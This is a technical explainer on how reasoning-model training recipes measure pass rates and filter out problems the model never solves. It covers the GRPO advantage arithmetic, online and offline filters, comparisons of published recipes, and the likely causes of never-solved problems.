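# Pass-rate filtering and the discarding of never-solved problems in the training of reasoning models

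## What is a pass rate, and why does a never-solved problem give no learning signal?

Pass-rate filtering means choosing a reasoning model's training problems by how often the model already solves them. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. Much of its skill at mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Many developers measure how often the model solves each problem, and some discard the problems it never solves because, by the arithmetic of the usual training algorithm, a problem contributes nothing when every attempt at it fails.

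In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's final answer, and the result sets the reward. For a mathematics problem, the program can compare the answer with a known one, and for a coding problem, it can run the model's code against tests. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of language-model training, summarises the procedure as a cycle of sampling several answers to each of several questions, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating this over the same data. The model is never shown a worked solution in this cycle, so a correct answer has to come from its own attempts.

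### Rollouts, groups and pass rates

A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, from the first word of reasoning to the final answer. The model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so one rollout can be right while another on the same problem is wrong. At each training step, the software samples several rollouts for the same problem, often 8 or 16, which are together called a group.

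In the simplest version of RLVR, a correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes the standard setup this way. The pass rate is the share of a model's rollouts on a problem that are correct. It depends on both the problem and the model, and it changes as the model trains.

"Pass rate" can mean either a model's underlying chance p of solving a problem on a single try or the share of correct answers in a sample of its attempts. The two can differ by chance. A model that solves a problem half the time will give three, four or five correct answers out of eight in only about 71% of groups. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *DRIFT* that estimates from 8 or 16 rollouts fluctuate a good deal even for a fixed model, so their training method smooths them with a running average.

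For filtering, a never-solved problem is one with no correct rollout in the sample, whatever its true pass rate p. Developers often report this as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k rollouts is correct, which equals 1 − (1 − p)^k if the rollouts are independent. In a recipe, "pass@64 = 0" means that none of 64 sampled rollouts was correct. A problem that the model solves one time in a hundred has roughly a 53% chance of getting that label. A never-solved problem also differs from an unanswerable one, which has no determinable answer.

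### The advantage, with two worked groups

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect and compares each rollout with the prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares each rollout with the rest of its group. The result of the comparison is the advantage:

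A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of a rollout becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly.

If two of the eight rollouts in a group are correct, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the general form for a binary reward: √((1 − p)/p) for a correct rollout and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one, where p is the share of correct rollouts in the group.

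If none of the eight rollouts in a group is correct, every reward is 0, so the mean and every difference from it are also 0. The standard deviation is 0 too, which would make each advantage 0/0, but in practice software adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so each advantage is exactly 0. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the group's contribution to the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model's parameters, is then a sum of eight terms, each multiplied by 0. The same happens when all eight rollouts are correct.

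| Correct out of 8 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout | Total upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none present | 0 |

The last column adds up the positive advantages in the group. With one success in eight, this sum is still about two thirds of its maximum, but with no successes it is zero. The drop is this steep partly because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a rare success. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) omits the division, so a lone success counts for much less, but a group with no successes still gets zero.

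Punishing wrong answers more heavily doesn't help either. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If two rollouts out of eight are correct, each of those two still gets +1.73, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change of scale. If all eight earn −1, the mean is also −1, so GRPO, which only compares rollouts within a group, has no difference to learn from.

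Eight wrong answers do carry some information, namely that those answers are wrong, but GRPO doesn't use it. The information is also limited because, as Luo and colleagues point out, making a wrong rollout less likely takes probability away from the tokens it used and spreads it over the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were, regardless of which one is correct.

A binary reward gives "I don't know" the same 0 as a wrong answer, so a group of four refusals and four wrong guesses yields no more signal than a group of eight wrong guesses. A reward with a separate value for declining would distinguish refusals from wrong guesses. If even one rollout in the group is correct, the refusals get a negative advantage along with the errors. *KARL* (2026) found that training on binary rewards improved accuracy on factual questions but suppressed abstention entirely.

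A never-solved problem gives no learning signal from its rewards, but it can still change the model. Many versions of GRPO also penalise the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. They measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, observe that this penalty still acts on a never-solved group, so the model can still change, but only back towards the reference and regardless of the reward. They warn that the model may even unlearn things on hard problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated problems with uniform rewards over 512 rollouts from a small mathematics model and likewise found that the KL term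 dominated the update. In recipes that drop the penalty, such as *DAPO*, a never-solved group has no effect except to take up a place in the batch that another problem could have used.

### How often a group carries no signal

If the rollouts are independent and each is correct with probability p, then all G of them are correct with probability p^G and all of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that a group carries no signal is the sum:

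p^G + (1 − p)^G

| True pass rate p | No signal, G = 8 | No signal, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 85.1% |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | 44.0% |
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 18.5% |
| 0.2 | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.3 | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a pass rate of 0.9 gives the same figures as 0.1. In the upper rows of the table, almost all of the groups that give no signal are ones in which every attempt failed. A group of eight is more likely than not to give a signal once the model solves the problem about 8% of the time, and a group of 16 once it solves it about 4% of the time. Larger groups therefore make some hard problems usable, but they require more rollouts on every problem and don't help with a problem whose true pass rate is zero.

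A dataset's average pass rate is a poor guide to how many groups will give no learning signal. *I-SDPO* (2026) points out that the share of all-wrong groups depends on the full distribution of pass rates. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem in one dataset, while in another it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both datasets have an average pass rate of 50%. With groups of eight attempts, fewer than one group in a hundred gives no signal in the first dataset, but every group gives none in the second.

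Real datasets lie in between, and the share of problems that give no learning signal is large. Agrawal and colleagues counted the problems on which two small Qwen2.5 models earned no reward at all, before and after one pass of GRPO over the training data. The share fell only a little. On MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, it went from 45.6% to 39.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 41.7% to 39.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model. On the harder DAPO-MATH set, it went from 82.9% to 78.2% for the smaller model and from 79.2% to 77.5% for the larger one. These models are weak by current standards. A stronger model would fail on fewer of the same problems, but developers also tend to give stronger models harder problems.

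He et al. report that 28–45% of groups were silent during training across five model sizes, counting all-correct groups as well as all-wrong ones. Runs with a higher share of silent groups early on tended to end with lower accuracy, and the early share accounted for about 62% of the variation in final accuracy across 245 runs. But the runs differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, which could plausibly affect both the share of silent groups and final accuracy. The correlation is therefore better evidence that a high early share predicts a poor result than that silent groups cause it.

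### Where the signal is strongest

The two ends of the scale give nothing, so it is natural to ask which pass rate gives most. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, who also report benchmark gains from filtering, offer a formula. They begin with an objective that rewards correct answers and subtracts β times the KL divergence from the starting model. β is thus the weight of the penalty on drift, and a large β keeps the model close to where it began. For any β above zero one can write down the ideal model under this objective. Bae and colleagues take a problem's learning signal to be the KL divergence between the starting model and that ideal, in other words how far there is to go. For a binary reward their result is:

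learning signal ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²)

The quantity p(1 − p) is the variance of a binary reward. It is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1, which makes problems of middling difficulty look like the best ones to train on. At the two ends the signal itself, and not just the lower bound, is zero. The ideal model only reweights answers that the starting model could already produce, and if none of them is correct, there is nothing to reweight. (Bae and colleagues extend the argument to some other kinds of reward, with the variance of the reward in place of p(1 − p).)

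The bound is an approximation for heavy penalties, not a strict inequality, because its proof assumes that 1/β is much smaller than 1 and drops the higher-order terms. The same paper gives an exact expression for the signal, log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β. At β = 1 and p = 0.5, the exact value is 0.120, just under the claimed minimum of 0.125. At β = 0.1 and the same p, it is about 4.3, against a claimed minimum of 12.5, and the peak has moved from p = 0.5 to about p = 0.1, towards harder problems. The formula does not apply to recipes with no KL penalty, where β = 0.

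Only the zeros at pass rates of 0 and 1 hold for every positive β. The GRPO advantages still provide a decent case for the middle of the scale. As *Max Out GRPO Signal* notes, the total upward push in a group is largest when half the rollouts are correct, whether or not the advantages are divided by the standard deviation.

The gradient also vanishes at pass rates of 0% and 100% in methods other than GRPO. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves an upper limit on a problem's expected gradient, which is the average over all the rollouts the model might produce. The limit is proportional to the standard deviation of the reward raised to the power 2/3, so when the reward hardly varies, the gradient is close to zero, however poor the model's answers are. The paper shows the same for PPO. For a binary reward, the standard deviation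 is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate, and the limit shrinks rather slowly. At a pass rate of 1%, it is still about a third of its value at 50%. The theorem therefore rules out any expected gradient when the pass rate is exactly zero, but it allows a sizeable one for problems the model solves occasionally.

Razin and colleagues also found that in supervised training, where the model learns to reproduce a given solution, the gradient need not vanish on a problem the model always fails. On some of their datasets, after a short round of supervised training on 1% of the inputs, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. Their experiments used small models and general text tasks, so the figures may not carry over to reasoning models. Still, a model may have a lot to learn from a problem it never solves, even though it can't learn it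 from its own unaided attempts.

### Filters and curricula

Developers handle groups that give no learning signal in a few ways. An offline filter removes problems before training begins, based on their measured pass rates. In a common form that Lambert describes, developers sample perhaps 16 answers to each problem from the starting model and keep the problems it solves between 20% and 80% of the time. An online filter removes groups during training, based on the rollouts just sampled, and usually draws more problems until the batch is full again, as in the dynamic sampling of *DAPO*. A curriculum sets when or how often problems of different difficulty appear, for instance by saving the hardest for last, and need not remove any.

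*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the drawbacks of online and offline filters. An online filter requires full rollouts to identify which groups to discard. If every problem in a dataset had a true pass rate of 5%, filling a batch with 16 usable groups of eight would take about 380 rollouts on average, of which training would use 128. An offline filter avoids this extra computation, but its measurements become outdated as the model changes.

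Online and offline filters also differ in what they discard. Under a binary reward, an online filter that removes only all-wrong and all-correct groups loses no learning signal at that step, and the removed problems may come up again later. An offline filter is applied once, based on the model's results before training improves it. In the MATH figures of Agrawal and colleagues, the share of problems that earned the smaller model no reward fell from 45.6% to 39.9% after a single pass, a net drop of about one in eight. An offline filter applied at the start would have removed all of these problems, including those that later began to earn reward.

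## Which training recipes discard never-solved problems?

ByteDance, Mistral and Microsoft have all published recipes that discard never-solved problems. The recipes for the Chinese models Kimi k1.5 and GLM-4.5, and an open recipe called Polaris, keep problems that a model has failed in all of eight or ten attempts, though writers on reasoning models often cite them as examples of discarding. Kimi k1.5's developers even drew such problems more often than any others. The recipes are easy to confuse because nearly every one measures pass rates and removes some problems on that basis. Many remove only easy problems, and among those that remove hard ones, only some give a problem another chance later.

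### Online filtering in DAPO and Olmo 3

The dynamic sampling of *DAPO* works during training. At each step the software draws 512 problems from a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, which the team had rewritten so that every answer is an integer and easy to check. The model produces 16 rollouts for each problem, and a group survives only if

0 < number correct < 16

The software adds the surviving groups to a buffer. It keeps drawing problems and repeating the procedure until the buffer holds enough groups for a full batch, and only then updates the model's parameters.

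The software always draws from the full dataset, so a problem filtered out at one step can return later. With 16 rollouts per draw, a problem with a true pass rate of 2% passes the filter about 28% of the time, even if the model doesn't improve. Only a problem whose pass rate stays at zero is never used in an update, and it still uses 16 rollouts each time the software draws it.

ByteDance's stated motive concerned the other end of the scale. The team had noticed that the number of problems with 16 correct rollouts kept rising during training, so that fewer and fewer groups in each batch contributed anything. Never-solved groups have the same defect, and the rule covers them too. (Adding it took the model from 42 to 50 on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics contest that developers use as a benchmark.)

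The condition counts correct answers and ignores rewards, which usually makes no difference. But *DAPO* also deducts up to one point from rollouts that run too long, so 16 wrong rollouts of different lengths may earn different rewards. GRPO could use that difference to train the model to be briefer, at least, but the condition discards the group. Similarly, if a developer kept the condition and added a separate reward for declining to answer, a group of ten wrong answers and six refusals would be discarded because it contains no correct rollout.

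*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a slightly different rule, which removes groups whose rewards are all identical. This rule would keep the group of ten wrong answers and six refusals. The two rules are equivalent with a binary reward, but with a ternary reward the choice between them determines whether a never-solved problem can teach a model to decline. The Olmo team also keeps the batch size constant with what it calls active sampling, a more efficient version of ByteDance's refilling.

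The number of never-solved problems these filters remove depends far more on the data than on the rule. *Visual Parallel Search* (2026), on a model that searches high-resolution images, reports that an online filter kept 688 groups in one run and rejected 1,048, or 60.4%. In a separate recipe, an offline filter cut 2,133 problems to 1,358. Of the 775 problems removed, the model always solved 759 and never solved 16. The developers used neither kind of filter for the model they finally selected, and 38 of its 800 training groups contained only wrong answers. Agrawal and colleagues found that two small models earned no reward on roughly four in ten MATH problems. A rule that drops both always-solved and never-solved problems would therefore remove hardly any never-solved problems from the image-search data but a large part of MATH.

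### Offline filtering in Magistral

The French company Mistral removed never-solved problems before training *Magistral* (2025), its first reasoning model. It started with a noisy collection of 699,000 mathematics problems. The team first removed proofs and multi-part questions, whose answers a program can't easily verify, and turned multiple-choice questions into open ones, which left 501,000 problems. Filtering by difficulty then reduced these to 38,000, fewer than 8%.

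The difficulty filter had two passes. In the first, the existing model Mistral Large 2 attempted each problem 16 times, and the team removed the problems it never solved and those it solved very often. They then trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the remaining problems by reinforcement learning, solely to grade problem difficulty. This stronger model attempted every problem in the original dataset 16 times, and the team again removed the easiest problems and those it never solved. They also removed problems on which most of this model's answers agreed with each other but not with the reference answer, since the reference was then probably wrong.

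The second pass went back over the whole collection, including the problems the first had discarded, partly to recover some of them. Mistral's reason was that Mistral Large 2 was too weak a judge. Used alone, it would have led the team to discard many difficult problems as unsolvable, and these were among the most valuable for training. The published counts give only totals, so it isn't known how many problems the second pass recovered, or how many of the 463,000 removed by the difficulty filter were too hard and how many too easy.

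Even the stronger grader, a 24-billion-parameter model, was only a substitute for the models being trained. Magistral Medium, the larger of the two models Mistral trained, started from Mistral Medium 3 and may have been able to solve problems that the grader failed 16 times. These problems were also never retested, even if the grader had failed them only by bad luck.

Mistral also applied an online filter that drops groups with zero advantage. Like the filter in *Olmo 3*, it depends on rewards. Mistral gave a rollout 0.1 for following the required format, whether or not the answer was right, so a group of wrong answers could survive if some followed the format and others didn't. The model would then learn about formatting from a problem it couldn't solve.

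### Kimi k1.5 postpones hard problems

Moonshot AI's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) estimated each problem's difficulty by having a model answer it ten times. The model had been through supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) but not yet reinforcement learning. The team used the pass rates to filter out most of the trivial problems and set no minimum pass rate.

Another Moonshot filter also targeted problems that were too easy to get right. The team asked a model to guess the answers to general questions without reasoning, and removed a question if any of eight guesses was correct. A model can be rewarded for answering such a question correctly even if it reasoned badly or not at all. For the same reason, the team excluded all multiple-choice and true/false questions.

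Hard problems came later in training. Moonshot began with easier tasks and moved gradually to harder ones, relying on the school-grade and difficulty labels that came with the data. Its argument for the delay was about cost: an early model yields few correct rollouts on very hard problems, so a limited computing budget is better spent elsewhere at first. The team also tracked the success rate s of each problem and sampled problems in proportion to

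1 − s

A never-solved problem has a weight of 1, so it comes up four times as often as a problem that the model solves three times in four, which has a weight of 0.25. This weighting favors never-solved problems rather than discarding them.

A drawback of Kimi k1.5's sampling rule is that it concentrates attempts on the problems where a group of attempts is most likely to provide no training signal. Its training algorithm differs from GRPO but also subtracts the group's average reward, so a group whose attempts all earn the same reward provides no signal. Moonshot presented the rule together with a method that starts with easier problems, which presumably limits the waste.

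After an initial phase, Moonshot also added a length reward, which penalises a wrong answer if its length is past the midpoint between the shortest and longest answers in its group. A group with no correct answer then has unequal rewards, so the model still learns from never-solved problems, but mainly to keep its wrong answers short, and little about how to solve them.

### Polaris keeps them and works around the empty groups

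An, Xie and colleagues, in *POLARIS*, measured difficulty by having the model they were about to train attempt each problem eight times, and they removed the problems it solved every time. This cut DeepScaleR, a public collection of 40,000 problems, to 26,000. They added 27,000 from a second collection, which gave them 53,000 problems for training a 7-billion-parameter model. To train Qwen3-4B, they filtered the 53,000 again using that model's own results, which left 30,000. During training they updated each problem's accuracy as new rollouts came in, and at the end of each stage they removed problems with accuracy above 0.9.

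An and colleagues removed the DeepScaleR problems that were solved in all 8 attempts and kept those that were never solved. Most problems in the dataset had pass rates at one extreme or the other, so the remaining set was weighted towards the hardest problems, as they intended. In their tests, training on this set gave better results than training on the full set or on a 19,000-problem version restricted to pass rates of one half or less.

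They still had to deal with groups in which every rollout failed. For some of these, the software keeps a buffer of earlier successes. If the model fails all eight attempts at a problem it solved in an earlier pass over the data, the software replaces one of the failures with a stored correct rollout. The group then has one success in eight, which is enough for GRPO to learn from. The buffer doesn't help with problems the model has never solved, because it has no correct rollouts for them. A second mechanism handles these by replacing any group with zero advantage with a copy of an informative group from the same batch. Unlike ByteDance's refilling, this needs no extra rollouts, but some problems count twice.

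In practice, Polaris and *DAPO* treat a problem that the model never solves in much the same way. The problem stays in the dataset and comes up from time to time, but it doesn't affect the update until a rollout succeeds. Polaris is a recipe that keeps never-solved problems, because its filters remove only easy ones. *DAPO* discards never-solved problems, but only for the current training step.

### GLM-4.5 seeks them out

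*GLM-4.5* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in two stages. The first used problems of moderate difficulty. The second used problems that the model failed in all eight rollouts but solved at least once in 512 (pass@8 = 0 and pass@512 > 0), drawn only from a pool with verified answers. An offline filter that discarded problems with no success in eight rollouts would have removed every problem in the second stage.

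Zhipu tested the switch from moderate to very hard problems on AIME 2024, averaging over 32 attempts at each problem. Accuracy kept rising after the switch, but levelled off in a comparison run that stayed with moderate problems. Zhipu reports these results as curves from a smaller experimental model, without scores in the text, and gives no such comparison for GLM-4.5 itself. The results support the claim that very hard problems can be useful late in training, but don't show how much they helped the released model.

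The selection rule admits problems of different difficulty. A problem with a true pass rate of 5% has about a 66% chance of producing eight failures in a row, and is then almost certain to be solved at least once in 512 attempts. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.2% has about a 63% chance of qualifying. When training on such problems begins, many groups will still contain no successes. The measurement also takes a lot of compute, since 512 rollouts would fill 32 training groups of 16.

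Zhipu's recipe excludes problems with no success in 512 attempts from its second stage. It does train on problems with no success in eight attempts if they are solved at least once in 512, so whether it discards never-solved problems depends on how many failed attempts count as "never."

### Recipes published in 2026

Some newer recipes discard never-solved problems, and others keep them. Among those that discard them, the most detailed account is in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a report on a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters. Microsoft measures difficulty twice, and it is fairly lenient toward hard problems in the offline measurement. Four models of different ability attempt each science or mathematics problem several times, and the team sorts the problems into difficulty brackets. If even the strongest model rarely succeeds, another model compares the reference answer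 with the strongest model's most common answer. The team keeps the problem if this judge prefers the reference.

The software discards problems online. The current model first produces 16 rollouts for a problem. If the share with a positive reward is between 0.05 and 0.8, which means 1 to 12 successes, the model produces a full group of 128. Otherwise the software discards the problem without generating the remaining rollouts. The full group must then have a pass rate between 0.1 and 0.8, which means 13 to 102 successes.

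Microsoft's rule is much stricter than ByteDance's. A problem that the model solves one time in twenty has a 56% chance of surviving a draw in *DAPO*, where a single success in 16 is enough. Under Microsoft's rule the chance is about 1%, because 128 rollouts contain six or seven successes on average and the rule requires 13. Microsoft AI justifies the second test by noting that nearly uniform groups provide little relative signal. But the filter removes most of the rarely solved problems along with the never-solved ones. Zhipu's second stage consists largely of problems that Microsoft's filter would reject.

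In *MARS*, Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same pass-rate band as Microsoft's first test, but applied it offline. They were training models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer graduate-level questions using web search. They cut 5 million public examples to 81,000 by removing duplicates, unclear questions and questions below graduate level. A 72-billion-parameter model with Google Search then attempted each question 16 times, and they kept the roughly 40,000 that it answered correctly 1 to 12 times.

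Chen and colleagues left out the never-answered questions both because they were difficult and because they might be ambiguous or have no definite answer. "I don't know" could be a good reply to such questions. Because they used a much larger model to measure pass rates, the filter probably kept many questions that the small models could not answer at the start. An offline filter removes the problems that the measuring model never solves, which may differ from those that the trained model never solves.

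*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) has the base model attempt each problem 16 times and removes only the problems the model never solves or always solves. *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026), which describes a model for scientific tasks, filters twice. Before training, it uses eight rollouts per problem to select the problems closest to intermediate difficulty. During training, dynamic sampling removes groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward.

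The recipe in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) avoids dynamic sampling on the grounds that oversampling can make training less efficient. It filters problems offline and stops attempting each one as soon as the outcome is clear. One success shows that the pass rate is above zero, but every attempt must fail before a problem is labeled never-solved. To reduce the problem of outdated measurements, the recipe uses intermediate versions of the model to filter the remaining parts of the dataset during training.

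For questions that call for web searches, the same recipe sets no minimum pass rate. A strong model answers each question 32 times from memory, and the filter keeps questions the model gets right less than 30% of the time, including those it never gets right. Keeping never-solved questions is reasonable if the model in training will be able to look things up.

Other recent recipes keep never-solved problems more generally. *Sage-Med* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, prioritized medical questions that a model answered correctly two to six times out of eight. It sent the remaining questions, including never-solved ones, to further selection, to review or to a pool for preserving existing skills. The full process, which also checked the questions and reference answers, reduced 2.5 million candidates to about 0.3 million. During training, the software estimates how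 likely a question's group of answers is to include both correct and incorrect ones, and samples questions accordingly. Every question keeps some chance of being selected, so a never-solved one can rise in priority if the model begins to solve it.

Several teams set only an upper limit on the pass rate. *AgentOmnia* (2026) samples its 5,000 training tasks evenly across pass rates from 0% to 80%. (The report writes this as "Pass@K" but evidently means a pass rate.) *S1-VL* (2026) keeps 20,000 scientific problems with a pass rate below 0.4 in ten attempts, a rule that allows problems at zero. *P1-VL* (2026), which uses physics olympiad problems, removes those with a pass rate above 0.7 and tries to recover those at exactly zero, which may be either very hard or badly formed. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA removed only problems that the model always solved, moved from easier to harder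 problems during training, and remeasured all pass rates when progress stalled.

*POLARIS V2*, the successor to Polaris, is harder to classify because it gives no rule for never-solved problems. An, Li and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model attempt each of 106,000 problems eight times. They discarded problems that were too easy or unsuitable for automatic evaluation, which left 14,000. Some of the problems that the model failed all eight times may have been discarded as unsuitable.

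They did change the reward for wrong answers, which can now earn up to 0.5 if the reasoning reaches intermediate results that also appear in correct rollouts on the same problem. For example, a wrong rollout that reaches three out of ten such results earns 0.3. Eight wrong rollouts may then have eight different rewards, so GRPO can compare them. Like the buffer in the first Polaris, this doesn't help if no rollout has ever solved the problem, because there are no intermediate results to match.

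Progress stopped after about 300 steps, and An and colleagues filtered the data again by a different measure. They removed problems on which the wrong rollouts had little in common with the correct ones, then trained for about 200 more steps. The score on AIME 2026 rose from 85.6 to 89.5, though some of the gain may come from the additional training. This filter depends on how much wrong rollouts differ from correct ones, which a pass rate does not measure.

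### The main recipes compared

In the table, "model in training" means that the measurements come from the current version of the model, so they change as it learns.

| Recipe | Who attempts the problems | Rollouts per problem | What the recipe drops | When | Never-solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Model in training | 16 | Groups with 0 or 16 correct | Every step | Out for that step; can return |
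| *Magistral* | Mistral Large 2, then a 24B grader | 16 in each pass | Never solved, easiest, or suspect reference answer | Before training; zero-advantage groups at every step | Out for good if the grader fails |
| Microsoft AI, MAI-Thinking-1 | Model in training | 16, then 128 | Outside 1–12 of 16, then outside 13–102 of 128 | Online, as problems come up | Out, with most rarely solved ones |
| Chen and colleagues, MARS | 72B model with web search | 16 | 0 or 13–16 correct | Before training | Out for good |
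| *Kimi k1.5* | Model after supervised fine-tuning | 10 | Most trivial problems | Before training | Stay; come later, then most often |
| An and colleagues, Polaris | The model about to be trained, then model in training | 8 | 8 of 8 correct; later, accuracy above 0.9 | Before training and after each stage | Stay |
| An and colleagues, Polaris V2 | 4B model | 8 | Too easy or unsuitable for checking; later, failures far from any correct solution | Before training and after about 300 steps | No stated rule |
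| *GLM-4.5* | Not named | 8 and 512 | All but problems with 0 of 8 and at least 1 of 512 correct | At the start of the second stage | Stay if one of 512 succeeds |
| *Sage-Med* | Model before reinforcement learning, then model in training | 8 at first | Nothing on pass rate alone; 2–6 correct get priority | Before and during training | Go to further selection, review or retention |

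## Is a never-solved problem faulty, out of reach, or only rarely solved?

A model may fail every sampled attempt at a problem because the reference answer is wrong, because the problem is beyond its ability, or because it solves the problem too rarely for a success to appear in the sample. Retests and training experiments show that a sizeable minority of never-solved problems can become solvable, but most stay unsolved even after substantial help. There are few good measurements of how many never-solved problems are faulty.

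### What a run of failures shows

A run of n failures limits how high the true pass rate p can plausibly be. The usual 95% upper bound is the value at which such a run would still happen 5% of the time. Setting the chance of n failures, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the true pass rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
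| 128 | 2.3% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 512 | 0.6% |

If a model fails all n attempts at a problem, the 95% upper confidence bound on its pass rate is close to 3/n for large n. After eight failures in eight attempts, the true pass rate could still be nearly one in three, although a model with that pass rate would fail all eight only one time in twenty.

Some hard problems also pass the filter by chance. If two problems each have a true pass rate of 5%, a filter that drops problems never solved in 16 rollouts would keep one and drop the other about half the time.

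The bound is the highest plausible pass rate for a never-solved problem, and the typical rate is well below it. Researchers can find out how far below by sampling again. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) resampled about 1,250 mathematics problems that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had failed eight times out of eight. In eight fresh rollouts per problem, with no training in between, the model solved 118 of the problems (9.5%) at least once, and 1.7% of the rollouts were correct. Both figures would fit if one problem in six had a pass rate of about 10% and the rest had a pass rate of zero, though other mixtures would fit too.

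A model can sometimes solve problems it has already failed more than a hundred times. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, had failed in all of 128 rollouts. When they sampled again, 0.57% of attempts were correct and pass@16 was 7.4%. GRPO can learn from such problems once an attempt succeeds.

### Six possible causes

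| Cause | What the rollouts tend to look like | What could make the problem usable |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | Many agree on one other answer | Correcting the reference |
| Underspecified problem | Answers vary with the reading chosen | Rewriting it, or treating it as unanswerable |
| Verifier error | Right answers in a form the program rejects | A better checker |
| Truncated output | Rollouts hit the length limit before answering | A higher limit or shorter reasoning |
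| Missing ability | Complete but wrong solutions | Easier problems, hints or solutions |
| Rare success | Complete but wrong solutions, with an occasional right one in a larger sample | More rollouts |

Problems that are out of reach and problems that are only rarely solved are the hardest to tell apart, since a small sample of attempts will usually contain no successes in either case. Even 512 failed attempts aren't enough to distinguish a pass rate of zero from one of 0.1%.

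Truncation is easier to detect, and it can be the main reason a problem is never solved. Lu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on problems that a smaller model did not always solve, with eight rollouts per problem. It failed all eight on 33.1% of the problems when each rollout was limited to about 16,000 tokens, and on 10.6% when the limit was about 64,000. Roughly two thirds of the problems never solved at the lower limit were therefore unsolved because of the limit. At a fixed limit of about 32,000 tokens, switching to a different model also moved 32.3% of the problems between the never-solved, sometimes-solved and always-solved groups.

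Qu and colleagues warn that a short length limit can make easy problems look hard. They add that training on such problems often goes well, because the model learns to shorten its reasoning until the answer fits. A filter that discards problems whose attempts were cut off, along with all other never-solved problems, therefore removes some that the model could learn from fairly easily.

### How many are faulty?

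*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (Zhu and Han, 2026) comes closest to measuring a fault rate. Zhu and Han sampled 64 rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B on each of 2,000 competition problems, and the model never solved 147 of them (about 7%). A much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then attempted those 147, and its answer matched the reference on 136. A reference answer is unlikely to be wrong if DeepSeek-V3.2 reached it independently, so at most the other 11 problems (7.5% of the 147) are good candidates for a fault. Some of those 11 may instead be too hard for DeepSeek-V3.2.

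This low figure applies to a dataset that Zhu and Han had already cleaned. They had dropped every problem on which another DeepSeek model, R1, disagreed with the reference answer. They had also dropped multiple-choice questions and any problem whose answer contained a comma, since automatic comparison often fails on lists of answers. In a raw collection, the share of never-solved problems that are faulty could be much higher, because a wrong reference answer makes a problem look unsolvable however capable the model is. The two DeepSeek models may also share some mistakes, in which case a few wrong reference answers would have survived both checks.

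*Magistral* removes problems whose reference answers are probably wrong by checking whether many of the grader's 16 solutions agree on a different answer, which requires no stronger model. If ten solutions give 42, two give the reference answer of 41, and the other four give various answers, the agreement on 42 is evidence that 41 is wrong, because independent mistakes seldom produce the same number.

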